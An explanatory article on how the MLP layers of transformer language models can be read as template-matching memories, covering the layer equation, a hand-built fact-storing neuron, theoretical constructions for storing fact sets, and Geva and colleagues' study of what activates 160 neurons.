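# Rows of MLP weight matrices as templates: how a transformer's MLP layers respond to concepts

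## What an MLP layer computes and why a row can be called a template

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between the words of a text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each word separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted 4d² weights in a typical attention layer and 8d² in a typical MLP layer, where d is the length of the vectors that pass through the model. MLP layers therefore hold about two-thirds of the parameters, so anyone who wants to know what a model has learned has to study them.

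An MLP layer compares its input with thousands of stored vectors, the rows of its first weight matrix. When the input matches a row closely enough to pass a threshold, a hidden unit, or neuron, switches on and adds a fixed vector to the layer's output. If a row matched exactly one concept, such as legal language or the names of rivers, a researcher could tell from its neuron when the layer detects that concept. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have tested how often neurons in real models can be read this way.

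### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. The model then keeps one running vector per token. Every attention layer and every MLP layer computes something from the running vectors and adds the result back to them, so at any depth a token's vector equals its embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It has d entries, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

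Only attention layers carry information from one token to another. An MLP layer applies the same function to the vector at each position separately. When it processes the token "England" in "Bank of England", it can respond to the name of the institution only if an attention layer has already added information about "Bank" to the vector at "England". Because the vector includes information from earlier layers, a neuron can detect a concept in it that is not apparent from the token alone.

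### The layer equation, one neuron at a time

In its plain form the layer computes

y = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b) + c

Here x is the token's vector, with d entries. W_in has n rows and d columns, and n is typically four times d. Multiplying W_in by x gives n numbers, to which the layer adds the n biases in b. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps every positive number and replaces every negative one with zero. W_out, which has d rows and n columns, turns the n results back into a vector of length d. The layer adds the constant vector c to get its output y, which the model then adds to the residual stream.

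A matrix times a vector equals the sum of the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. Applied to W_out, this rule splits the layer into separate neurons without any approximation:

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + c

Row i of W_in, written wᵢ, is the neuron's template. Its match score is wᵢ · x + bᵢ (often called the "pre-activation" in the literature), and its activation is aᵢ. Its output vector is vᵢ, column i of W_out.

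Suppose d is 3, x is (2, 1, 0), and the layer has two neurons and no constant vector. The first neuron has the template (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1, so its match score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is also its activation. If its output vector is (0, 0, 1), it adds (0, 0, 2) to the residual stream. The second neuron has the template (−1, 0, 1) and a bias of 0, so its match score is −2, which ReLU turns into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. The residual stream changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 2).

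Geva and colleagues pointed out that this sum closely resembles an older design, the key-value neural memory. Such a memory takes the dot product of the input with each of its keys, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and returns the average of its values weighted by those proportions. An MLP layer skips the conversion into proportions, so each neuron above its threshold adds its output vector at full strength, however many others are active.

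Later papers have adopted the terms "key" and "value" but don't always mean the same things by them. Geva and colleagues use "key" for a row of the first matrix. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, describes both this per-neuron reading and a per-layer one, in which the key is the whole vector of activations and the second matrix maps it to a value. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), a key is a single neuron's activation. "Template" avoids this confusion because it refers only to the row.

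Papers also differ in how they lay out the matrices. The equation above gives each neuron one row of W_in and one column of W_out. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) has the same layout, and so do *Distributed Specialization* (2025) and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). *KnowledgeDebugger* and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) put the templates in columns instead. Four of the works named so far use all four possible combinations:

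| Work | Template of a neuron | Output vector of a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Refusal* | row of the first matrix | column of the second matrix |
| Geva and colleagues | row of the first matrix | row of the second matrix |
| *KnowledgeDebugger* | column of the first matrix | column of the second matrix |
| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | column of the first matrix | row of the second matrix |

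The differences are only a matter of convention, but a reader who takes rows from a transposed matrix gets meaningless vectors. The reader can check the orientation from the matrix's dimensions, since there must be n templates, each with d entries, as many as the residual stream has.

Real models also differ from the plain equation in ways that matter. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets slightly negative values through. Several current families, including Llama-3 and Qwen3, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input rows and the layer multiplies their results.

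### What counts as a match

The dot product of a template and an input multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically,

w · x = (length of w) × (length of x) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Cosine similarity, a more familiar measure of likeness, is cos θ alone. The dot product also counts how long the vectors are, and this can reverse a ranking. Against the template (1, 0), the input (2, 0) has a perfect cosine of 1 and a dot product of 2. The input (6, 8) has a cosine of only 0.6 and a dot product of 6. Johnson (2019), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on linear classifiers, gives the same lesson with a photograph: halve the value of every pixel and, leaving the bias aside, every score halves too, although the picture still shows the same thing.

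The length of the input matters less inside a transformer than these examples suggest, because the model normalizes the vector before it reaches the MLP layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the root mean square of all d entries, so every vector has length √d. (Learned scale factors usually follow, but one can fold them into W_in.) For any single neuron, ranking inputs by match score then gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

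Templates still differ in length between neurons, and with ReLU the length is partly arbitrary. If you multiply a neuron's row and bias by ten and divide its output vector by ten, its activation becomes ten times as large but the layer's output doesn't change. An activation of 8 on one neuron is therefore not evidence of a better match than an activation of 2 on another.

The bias sets the threshold. A neuron is active when w · x exceeds −b, so with a bias of −5, a dot product of 4 produces no activation and a dot product of 7 produces an activation of 2. The threshold is useful because templates are rarely at exact right angles to everything irrelevant, so irrelevant inputs often produce small dot products. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that a negative bias lets a network discard small amounts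 of this noise.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a template's dot product with x equals, up to the normalization, its dot product with the token's embedding plus its dot products with the output of each earlier layer. Several contributions that are too weak alone can together exceed a neuron's threshold.

A match is therefore a weaker condition than the word suggests. The inputs for which w · x equals −b form a flat boundary through the space of possible vectors, and the neuron is active for every input on one side of it. The input need not resemble the template in any other way. In a model with d = 1,024, the template picks out one direction, and the dot product does not depend on the input's components in the 1,023 directions at right angles to it, so two inputs can have the same match score and otherwise have very little in common.

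### Templates in image classifiers

Teachers of image recognition use the word "template" for the rows of a linear classifier, a much simpler system. The classifier has a single matrix W, with one row for each class of image, and it assigns an image to the class whose row gives the highest score. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a copy of the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, describes this as template matching, where each row is a learned template, or prototype, and the classifier uses dot products to find the one that fits the image best. The notes compare this to finding the most similar training image, except that the classifier keeps only one image per class, and that image is learned rather than taken from the training set.

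The description is easy to take literally, because each row of W has the same shape as an image and can be displayed as one. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the image and the row both contain 3,072 numbers. A row for ships might well have positive weights on blue at the edges of the image, where there is often water.

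The printed row for horses seems to show a horse with two heads. The training images include horses facing left and right, and training merges the two views because a single row has to give both a high score. The car template is red, which the notes take as a hint that CIFAR-10 has more red cars than cars of any other colour. Johnson concludes that one template cannot capture several modes of the data.

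A hidden layer lets a network use several templates for one class. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* gives the example of one hidden neuron that detects green cars facing left and another that detects blue cars facing the front, with a later layer that adds their activations into a car score. An MLP layer has the same structure. W_in contains the templates, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and W_out combines the results.

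The analogy has limits. The classifier's horse row has a name before training begins because its output is the horse score. Neurons in a transformer have no assigned names, so a researcher who thinks one detects horses has to show that it does. The researcher also can't view the neuron's row as an image, because its entries correspond to coordinates of the residual stream rather than pixels. Finally, the classifier picks the class with the highest score, while the MLP layer adds the outputs of all active neurons.

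Like the two-headed horse template, a row in an MLP layer can combine several patterns. An MLP layer has thousands of rows, so it has less need than a ten-row classifier to merge two views of one thing, but a language model has far more than ten things to represent. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it activates on several apparently unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions.

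### Why researchers inspect single neurons

Because templates can be mixtures, studying individual rows rather than weighted combinations of them needs a justification. The usual one is that the nonlinearity makes the hidden coordinates special. To see why, it helps to start with a place where coordinates are not special.

If we apply a rotation R to every vector x in the residual stream, we can adjust the weight matrices to compensate, replacing each template w with Rw and rotating the vectors that layers add to the stream in the same way. Rotation preserves dot products, so Rw · Rx equals w · x and every match score stays the same. Apart from details of the normalization, the model makes the same predictions, even though the coordinates of its residual stream have changed. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 of the stream to represent anything in particular.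 Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

The same manoeuvre fails in the hidden layer, because ReLU acts on each hidden coordinate separately. Suppose that two neurons have match scores (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the scores by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). One can still reorder the neurons, or rescale one as described above, but blending two neurons into two new ones generally changes the function that the layer computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) describes the activation function as breaking the symmetry between directions, and reserves the word "neuron" for the directions that it singles out.

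In large transformers, training produces a few residual stream coordinates with values up to 20 times those of any other, which should not happen if all coordinates were equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They then trained a version whose normalization treats all directions alike, rotated it at random, and found only a tiny change in its test loss, so the model did not depend on the special coordinates. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. The argument about rotation therefore still describes what the model's function requires, even though training can produce outliers that the function does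 not need.

For the hidden layer, the argument shows only that it is sensible to ask what a single neuron represents. It does not guarantee that features correspond to individual neurons, and the same group reported in 2022 that neurons matching a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

### Comparison, concept and use

Calling a row a template can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of support. At a minimum, it means that the layer compares the row with its input. This is true by construction, because the layer equation contains their dot product. It is true even of an untrained network with random weights, so we can't learn anything about concepts from the comparison alone.

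A more ambitious reading is that the row matches one concept, which is an empirical claim. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)" in the input. A set of patterns could be three ways of referring to a date, or it could be unrelated things such as dates, chess openings and French verbs. The claim that a row matches a concept is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the row is compared with the input. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes the key as measuring how well the input matches the neuron's learned pattern. This is trivially correct if the pattern is just the vector itself, but it needs evidence if the pattern is something a person would recognize.

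That evidence has to cover both whether the neuron activates when the concept is present and whether the concept is present when the neuron activates. A neuron can respond to every mention of a river but also to many other things, or it can respond only to rivers but miss most of them. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues expected MLP neurons to be relatively easy to interpret, given the activation function and the large number of neurons, but found them much harder to interpret than attention heads, the units of an attention layer. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

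Finally, calling a row a template for rivers may imply a causal claim, that the model uses the match and the neuron's activity changes the model's predictions. A neuron might track rivers perfectly but not affect any prediction, because its output vector is too short or a later layer cancels what it adds. Its effect might also be the opposite of what its trigger suggests. Elhage and colleagues saw some MLP neurons whose output vectors point almost directly away from their templates, which may mean that these neurons delete information from the residual stream. To test whether the model uses a neuron, researchers can ablate it by setting its activation to zero, or to its average, and measure how the output changes. A large change shows that the neuron matters on those inputs, but not that its row matches a single concept, because a neuron that responds to a jumble of unrelated things can matter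 too.

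## A layer set by hand to store one fact

A template is easiest to study in a layer whose weights we set by hand, because we know what each row stands for. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, describes a layer that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

The example assumes that one direction in the residual stream represents the first name Michael, another the surname Jordan and another basketball, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. To keep the arithmetic exact, we can make them unit vectors at right angles and call the vectors for the two names M and J. A vector's dot product with M is then 1 if the vector encodes the first name Michael and 0 if it doesn't. The name "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, so an attention layer must already have copied the first name to the position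 of "Jordan", where the vector is now M + J.

### The neuron as an AND gate

We give one neuron the template M + J, a bias of −1 and the basketball direction as its output vector. Since (M + J) · x equals M · x + J · x, the match score is one less than the number of these two names present. Other names have directions perpendicular to M and J, so they don't affect the score.

| Input | Template · input | Match score | Activation | Layer adds |
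|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Marie Curie | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The neuron acts as an AND gate, switching on only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. It needs both the bias and the ReLU to do this. Without them the layer would be linear, and it would add half as much of the basketball direction for "Michael Phelps" as for "Michael Jordan".

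After the layer, the vector for "Michael Jordan" is M + J + basketball, and later layers can use the basketball component to predict the next word. As Sanderson and Sun point out, the output vector could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls or the number 23. One neuron could therefore supply several facts about the same person, though neurons this clean are rare in real models.

### False activations from overlap, length and bias

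"Michael Phelps" has a match score of exactly 0, so even a small increase switches the neuron on. Suppose the Phelps direction, P, is not quite perpendicular to J, and their dot product is 0.3. The match score for "Michael Phelps" is then 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and the layer incorrectly adds 0.3 times the basketball direction to his vector.

A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't avoid such overlaps, though it can keep each one small. Two unit vectors 85 degrees apart have a dot product of 0.087. Sanderson and Sun cite a viewer's calculation that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can fit more than 40 billion directions spaced about that far apart. But small overlaps add up. If a vector encodes "Michael" along with five other features that each overlap with J by 0.087, its match score is 0.435.

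The length of the input can cause larger errors. Sanderson and Sun deliberately ignore what it would mean for a dot product with one of the directions to exceed 1. If the surnames are again perpendicular, doubling the vector for "Michael Phelps" raises the template's dot product with it from 1 to 2 and the match score from 0 to 1, so the neuron responds to Phelps as it does to Jordan at normal length. Doubling the vector for "Michael Jordan" raises the activation from 1 to 3, since the bias does not grow with the input. Halving that vector lowers the match score to 0, so the neuron does not activate for the name it was built to detect.

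The choice of bias decides how much disturbance the neuron can tolerate. At −0.5, "Michael Phelps" and "Alexis Jordan" both produce an activation of 0.5. At 0, either name alone is enough, and the AND gate has become an OR gate. At −2, even the full name fails. Any bias from −1 down to just above −2 gives a working AND gate in the undisturbed example, which means that −1 is at the very edge of the range. A bias of −1.5 is safer. "Michael Jordan" then has a match score of 0.5, and "Michael Phelps" has −0.2 even with the overlap of 0.3. (Doubling the output vector restores the full unit of basketball.)

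Without normalization before the layer, any input with a positive dot product with the template would activate the neuron if it were long enough, whatever the bias. Suppose the model scales every vector to length 1. RMSNorm scales them to length √d, but we can absorb that constant into the template. Our template has length √2, so its dot product with a normalized input is √2 · cos θ, and with a bias of −1 the neuron is active when θ is less than 45 degrees. "Michael Jordan" is at 0 degrees, so it activates the neuron. "Michael Phelps" is at 60 degrees, or 49 with the overlap, so the neuron stays off however long the original vector was.

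The drawback of normalization is that everything else in the vector now affects the score. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" also encodes two unrelated features of the same size, such as that the text is in English and that the sentence is a question. Its length before normalization is then 2 rather than √2, and its angle to the template is exactly 45 degrees, so the neuron switches off. A vector in a real model probably encodes far more than four features. The neuron would need a lower threshold to detect the name, and it would then also respond to more partial matches.

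### Two facts in one layer

We can add a second neuron for Phelps, with the template M + P, a bias of −1 and a swimming direction as its output vector. We leave out the normalization and keep the overlap of 0.3 between the surnames. For "Michael Phelps" the Phelps neuron has an activation of 1 and the Jordan neuron 0.3, so the layer's output is

y = 1 · swimming + 0.3 · basketball

For "Michael Jordan", the output is 1 · basketball + 0.3 · swimming. Both outputs contain an error, but the model still picks the right sport, by a margin of 0.7, if it chooses the word whose direction has the highest dot product with the output.

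The margin shrinks as the layer stores more facts. Suppose we add neurons for four more basketball players called Michael, whose surnames each overlap with Phelps by 0.3. For "Michael Phelps", the five basketball neurons each have an activation of 0.3, so together they add 1.5 of basketball, while the swimming neuron adds 1 of swimming. The layer gives the wrong answer, even though every template is the one we intended and the neuron for the correct fact is the most active.

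### One linear map for each set of active neurons

For any one input, each neuron is either on or off. We can write this as a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The layer equation becomes

y = W_out · D(x) · (W_in · x + b) + c

y = [W_out · D(x) · W_in] · x + [W_out · D(x) · b + c]

As long as x changes without switching any neuron on or off, both brackets stay constant, so the layer multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The matrix, W_out · D(x) · W_in, is the layer's Jacobian, which gives the change in the output for a small change in the input. It equals the sum of vᵢwᵢᵀ over the active neurons. Each vᵢwᵢᵀ takes the dot product of its input with the template wᵢ and multiplies the output vector vᵢ by the result.

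In the two-neuron layer, "Michael Jordan" activates both neurons because of the overlap, and the Jacobian is

basketball · (M + J)ᵀ + swimming · (M + P)ᵀ

Applied to M + J, this gives 2 · basketball + 1.3 · swimming. The biases subtract one unit of each and leave the output we found before. If we strengthen "Michael" by 0.1, the layer adds another 0.1 of both sports. For "Marie Curie" no neuron is on and the Jacobian is zero, so small changes to the input have no effect at all. (With a smooth activation function such as GELU, the Jacobian changes gradually instead of jumping when a neuron switches on.)

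*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) develops this observation into a theory of whole networks. The theory is built on max-affine splines, functions whose value at each point is the largest of several affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). A ReLU neuron is the simplest useful case, since its activation is the larger of 0 and w · x + b. The pieces of a max-affine spline determine the regions where each one applies, whereas for splines in general the regions have to be chosen separately. For instance, the Jordan neuron's weights and bias determine the flat boundary where it switches on, (M + J) · x = 1.

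Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that many networks, including standard convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, are compositions of affine splines. On each region of input space, the whole network therefore multiplies the input by one matrix and adds one constant vector. In a classifier, each row of that matrix is a template for one class, like the rows of a linear image classifier. Balestriero and Baraniuk call deep networks "template matching machines" and connect them to the matched filter, an engineering method that is optimal for detecting a known signal in a certain kind of random noise. That optimality result applies to fixed templates, but the network's templates change from one region to the next.

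These templates are sums of rows of W_in. The rows are fixed, and the input determines which of them the layer adds together. In the layer with five basketball players called Michael, the input "Michael Phelps" turns on all five of their neurons, so the effective template for basketball is the sum of their rows, which is 5M plus the five surnames. No single neuron has that template. For "Marie Curie", the effective template is zero.

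Balestriero and Baraniuk also added a training penalty that pushes the class templates towards right angles with each other, and reported better classification on three standard image datasets. This is consistent with overlap between templates causing errors. Their exact result applies to a ReLU MLP layer on its own but not to a whole transformer, because attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input.

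### Storing a whole fact set

Storing each fact in its own neuron takes many parameters. In GPT-3, a template and an output vector have 12,288 entries each, so one neuron uses about 24,600 parameters. The model's 96 MLP layers have about 4.7 million neurons in total, so under this scheme they could respond to at most 4.7 million people or things.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a layer's weights to store many facts much more efficiently. The paper defines a fact set as a list of key vectors, each paired with a value vector. For example, the key for "France" might be paired with the value for "Paris". A layer stores the set if, for every key, its output has a higher dot product with the correct value than with any other value. We applied this same test to Jordan and Phelps.

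A layer that stores a value for each of F keys, with V possible values per key, needs at least F · log₂ V bits, because there are V^F different fact sets and each needs a different setting of the weights. If every parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must therefore grow at least in proportion to F · log V. For 16,384 facts with as many possible values, the minimum is 14 bits per fact.

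The 2025 construction uses a gated MLP. The layer applies the activation function to the dot product of the input with one of a neuron's two rows, the gate row, and multiplies the result by the other row's dot product. Dugan and colleagues start with artificial keys that have a 1 in one position and a −1 in another. In three dimensions, two of these keys are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Suppose that we want the layer to return the number 5 for one and 2 for the other. A single neuron can do both:

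- Its gate row is (1, 0, 0). After ReLU, the gate is 1 for these two keys and 0 for the four other keys of this type.
- Its other row is (0, −5, −2), which has a dot product of 5 with (1, −1, 0) and 2 with (1, 0, −1).

Three such neurons cover all six keys, and in d dimensions each neuron covers d − 1 keys. Each neuron's rows work as a small lookup table. Knowing only that a neuron is on narrows the input to d − 1 keys, and you need the size of its activation to tell them apart.

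Real keys are less tidy, so the general method draws the gate rows at random. Once these are fixed, the output depends linearly on the entries of the other rows, and solving a system of linear equations gives those entries. The paper proves that, for common smooth activation functions, a solution exists for almost every set of keys if those other rows have at least F entries in total. This takes about 2F parameters but returns only one number per key. A value vector has d numbers, so repeating the procedure for each one would take on the order of d · F parameters.

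Dugan and colleagues avoid most of this overhead because the output only needs a higher dot product with the correct value than with any other. The best output can therefore differ from the value itself. If the values are (1, 0) and (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) has a higher dot product with (2, 0) than with (1, 0), and the best output for retrieving (1, 0) is (−1, 0). The method picks the output direction that best separates each value from the others, then uses a random matrix to compress these directions to a number of coordinates proportional to log V. This compression approximately preserves dot products, so the correct value still ranks first after the layer expands the coordinates again.

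The total number of parameters is proportional to F · log V, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor when the values are well spread out. If the values are crowded together, the number rises by a factor of 1/ρ². Here ρ, the "decodability", is the smallest margin between a value and a rival, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors, under the best choice of outputs. When size is measured in bits instead, the construction is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, according to *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues.

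### Random templates that store facts

Several of the same researchers then found a simpler method, described in *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They draw both input rows of every neuron at random and never adjust them. A neuron's activation is the product of the two rows' dot products with the input. To store a fact, they compute every neuron's activation for the fact's key, multiply the value vector by each activation, and add each result to that neuron's output vector. Every output vector ends up as a weighted sum of all the stored values.

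For a new input q, the layer returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key's activations are to those of q. On average, this similarity is proportional to (k · q)² for a stored key k. If the vectors have length 1, (k · q)² is 1 for an exact match but only 0.09 when k · q is 0.3. The design is a variant of a Hebbian memory, an older model that stores pairs by adding up products of keys and values.

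The danger is the one we met with the five basketball players, that many small errors add up to more than the correct answer. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that with high probability

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C · √(F · log F / (n · d))

where n is the number of neurons and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the correct fact and the subtracted term from all the others. To keep the margin positive, n · d has to grow in proportion to F · log F, and the layer has 3 · n · d parameters, so the cost again matches the minimum up to a constant. For unevenly spread vectors, the bound includes further factors that measure how crowded the keys and values are.

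This result counts against reading facts off the rows. The templates are random numbers chosen before the facts are, and they match no concept. The output vectors contain all the information about the facts, and no single neuron holds any one fact.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that every MLP layer of the usual form is exactly a Hebbian memory, once we correct for correlations between its activations. The stored pairs can be almost any sufficiently large set of inputs and the layer's outputs for them, and the resulting memory will reproduce the layer's output on every input. The theorem holds even for an untrained layer with random weights, so we can't use it to determine which facts, if any, a trained layer has learned.

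### Constructed layers compared with trained ones

In tests on random fact sets, the 2025 construction needed about 20 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. The best version of the 2026 construction, which fits its rows to the keys and values instead of leaving them random, needed 6 to 10 times as many. The parameter counts grow at the same rate with the number of facts, but this doesn't establish that trained layers use the same mechanism.

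In one of the 2026 experiments, Garcia and colleagues trained a gated layer with 512 neurons, on vectors with 256 entries, to store who wrote each of 16,384 books. It recalled 99.98% of them, or 32 facts per neuron and about 24 parameters per fact. A layer that was constructed rather than trained needed 1,024 neurons to come close to perfect recall, or about 48 parameters per fact. Using one plain neuron per fact would have needed at least 512 parameters per fact.

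A layer that works alone may still fail inside a transformer, because the attention layer gives it only an approximate copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences in which a key appears among meaningless tokens and the model must produce the matching value. A layer with a barely positive margin answered every exact key correctly, but the transformer containing it made mistakes unless the margin was clearly above zero. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues) reports that the block can tolerate an error in the key on the order of √(d / (F · log F)), which shrinks as the layer stores more facts.

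The Jacobian determines how much a small error in the key changes the output. Dugan and colleagues found that rescaling the value vectors to spread them out lets a layer store more facts, but also makes it more sensitive to its input, and transformers use such layers less reliably.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to alter the transformer's architecture to make it use a constructed MLP layer, as they explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. They removed residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP layer, and they froze parts of the attention layer that might otherwise have memorized the facts. When they then replaced the MLP layer with one that stored different facts, the altered one-layer transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time without further training. This is good evidence that it read the facts from the MLP layer, but weaker evidence about ordinary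 language models, which have many layers and keep their residual connections.

Garcia and colleagues came closest to a real model in a test with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba. They recorded 500,000 input-output pairs from its middle MLP layer and built new layers to store samples of 512 to 16,384 pairs. The number of parameters they needed still grew roughly as F · log F, so the method works with the uneven vectors of a trained model. A construction like this proves what an MLP layer can do with suitable weights. Researchers have to examine trained neurons directly to find out what weights training produces, and whether Qwen's own rows look more like the Michael Jordan template or the random ones.

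## Reading 160 neurons from the texts that activate them

In 2020, Geva and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether the rows of W_in match patterns that a person would recognize. They sampled 160 neurons from a trained language model, found the texts that activated each one most strongly, and asked people what those texts had in common.

### From neural memories to MLP layers

The comparison between MLP layers and memories began with networks that had an explicit memory. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) built a network that reads a few statements about who went where and then answers questions such as "Where is the apple?" It turns each statement into two vectors, the key and the value of a key-value memory, and looks up the answer with the question's vector as the input.

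The vectors in this memory come from the input, so they change with each text, while an MLP layer's templates and output vectors are weights and stay the same. Despite this difference, one version of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, noted the resemblance in an appendix, according to Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber's *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022).

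Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used the resemblance to design a new architecture. They removed the MLP layers and gave each attention layer extra pairs of key and value vectors that stay the same for every text. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, such a network with 114 million parameters did as well as a transformer with 209 million. Without the extra pairs, the network performed poorly. Geva and colleagues accepted that the redesign works, but pointed out that it shows little about what the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer store.

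Leaving biases aside, an MLP layer differs formally from such a memory only in the function it applies to the match scores. The memory uses softmax, which turns the scores into proportions by replacing each score s with e^s and dividing by the total, and the layer uses ReLU or a similar function. For three neurons with scores of 3, 1 and −2, ReLU gives activations of 3, 1 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Adding a fourth neuron with a score of 3 cuts the first neuron's softmax share to 0.47 but leaves its ReLU activation at 3. If every score is negative, no ReLU neuron adds anything, but a softmax memory still returns a weighted average of its values.

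The difference between ReLU and softmax matters in practice. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested a model that kept separate MLP layers and only replaced ReLU with softmax, and it did worse than their merged design. ReLU also makes neurons easier to interpret, because a neuron's activation depends only on the input and the neuron's own row and bias. We can therefore find which texts activate it without considering the other 4,095 neurons in its layer.

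### Scoring every prefix in the training text

The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, 65,536 in total, and a residual stream with 1,024 entries. Baevski and Auli had trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, about one in 410.

They then split the training text into sentences and scored every prefix of every sentence. "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each prefix, they took the last token's vector as it entered the neuron's layer and used it to compute the neuron's activation. Because of the attention layers, this vector reflects the whole prefix and not just its last word. They left out the bias, which doesn't affect how a single neuron ranks the prefixes.

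For each neuron, Geva and colleagues kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations as its trigger examples. One annotator, a graduate student in natural language processing, looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They chose this minimum because they thought random sentences were unlikely to share a pattern that often. The annotator described each pattern and classified it as "shallow", such as a repeated word or phrase, or "semantic", such as a shared topic. One prefix could count towards several patterns.

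They searched the training text because they assumed that the patterns come from the examples the model had learned from. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, which Irie and colleagues set out for any linear layer. In plain gradient descent, each training step adds a multiple of the layer's input vector to each row. After T inputs, a row is therefore

w = w₀ + e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e_T x_T

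where w₀ is the random starting row, x₁ to x_T are the inputs that the layer received during training, and each e is a number that depends on the model's error at that step. The row's dot product with a new input x is

w · x = w₀ · x + e₁(x₁ · x) + e₂(x₂ · x) + … + e_T(x_T · x)

So a template is its random initial values plus a weighted sum of training inputs. An input's weight is positive if training raised the neuron's match score on it and negative if training lowered it. Irie and colleagues stored these inputs while training a small language model of an older type. For a test sentence about a warship, the three training passages with the highest dot products with it were also about warships and had a similar sentence structure.

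The equation explains why a template might resemble texts from the training set, but not why it should resemble only one kind. The sum covers all of training, so it can mix unrelated texts, just as the linear classifier's horse template mixes horses facing left and right. The equation is also exact only for plain gradient descent, because Adam's updates are not simple multiples of the input.

### The patterns that annotators found

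The annotators found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, between 65% and 80% of the trigger examples fitted at least one pattern. Three of the neurons that Geva and colleagues present are:

| Neuron | Pattern | A trigger example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 449 | ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
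| Layer 6, neuron 2546 | military, and ends with "base" or "bases" | "Bombers flying missions to Rabaul and other Japanese bases" |
| Layer 13, neuron 2989 | ends with a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |

The layer 1 neuron could be responding to a single word. The layer 6 neuron's examples share a word and a subject, while the layer 13 neuron's examples need not share any particular word. This fits the overall trend, with shallow patterns more common in layers 1 to 9, where the trigger examples often ended with the same word, and semantic patterns more common in layers 10 to 16.

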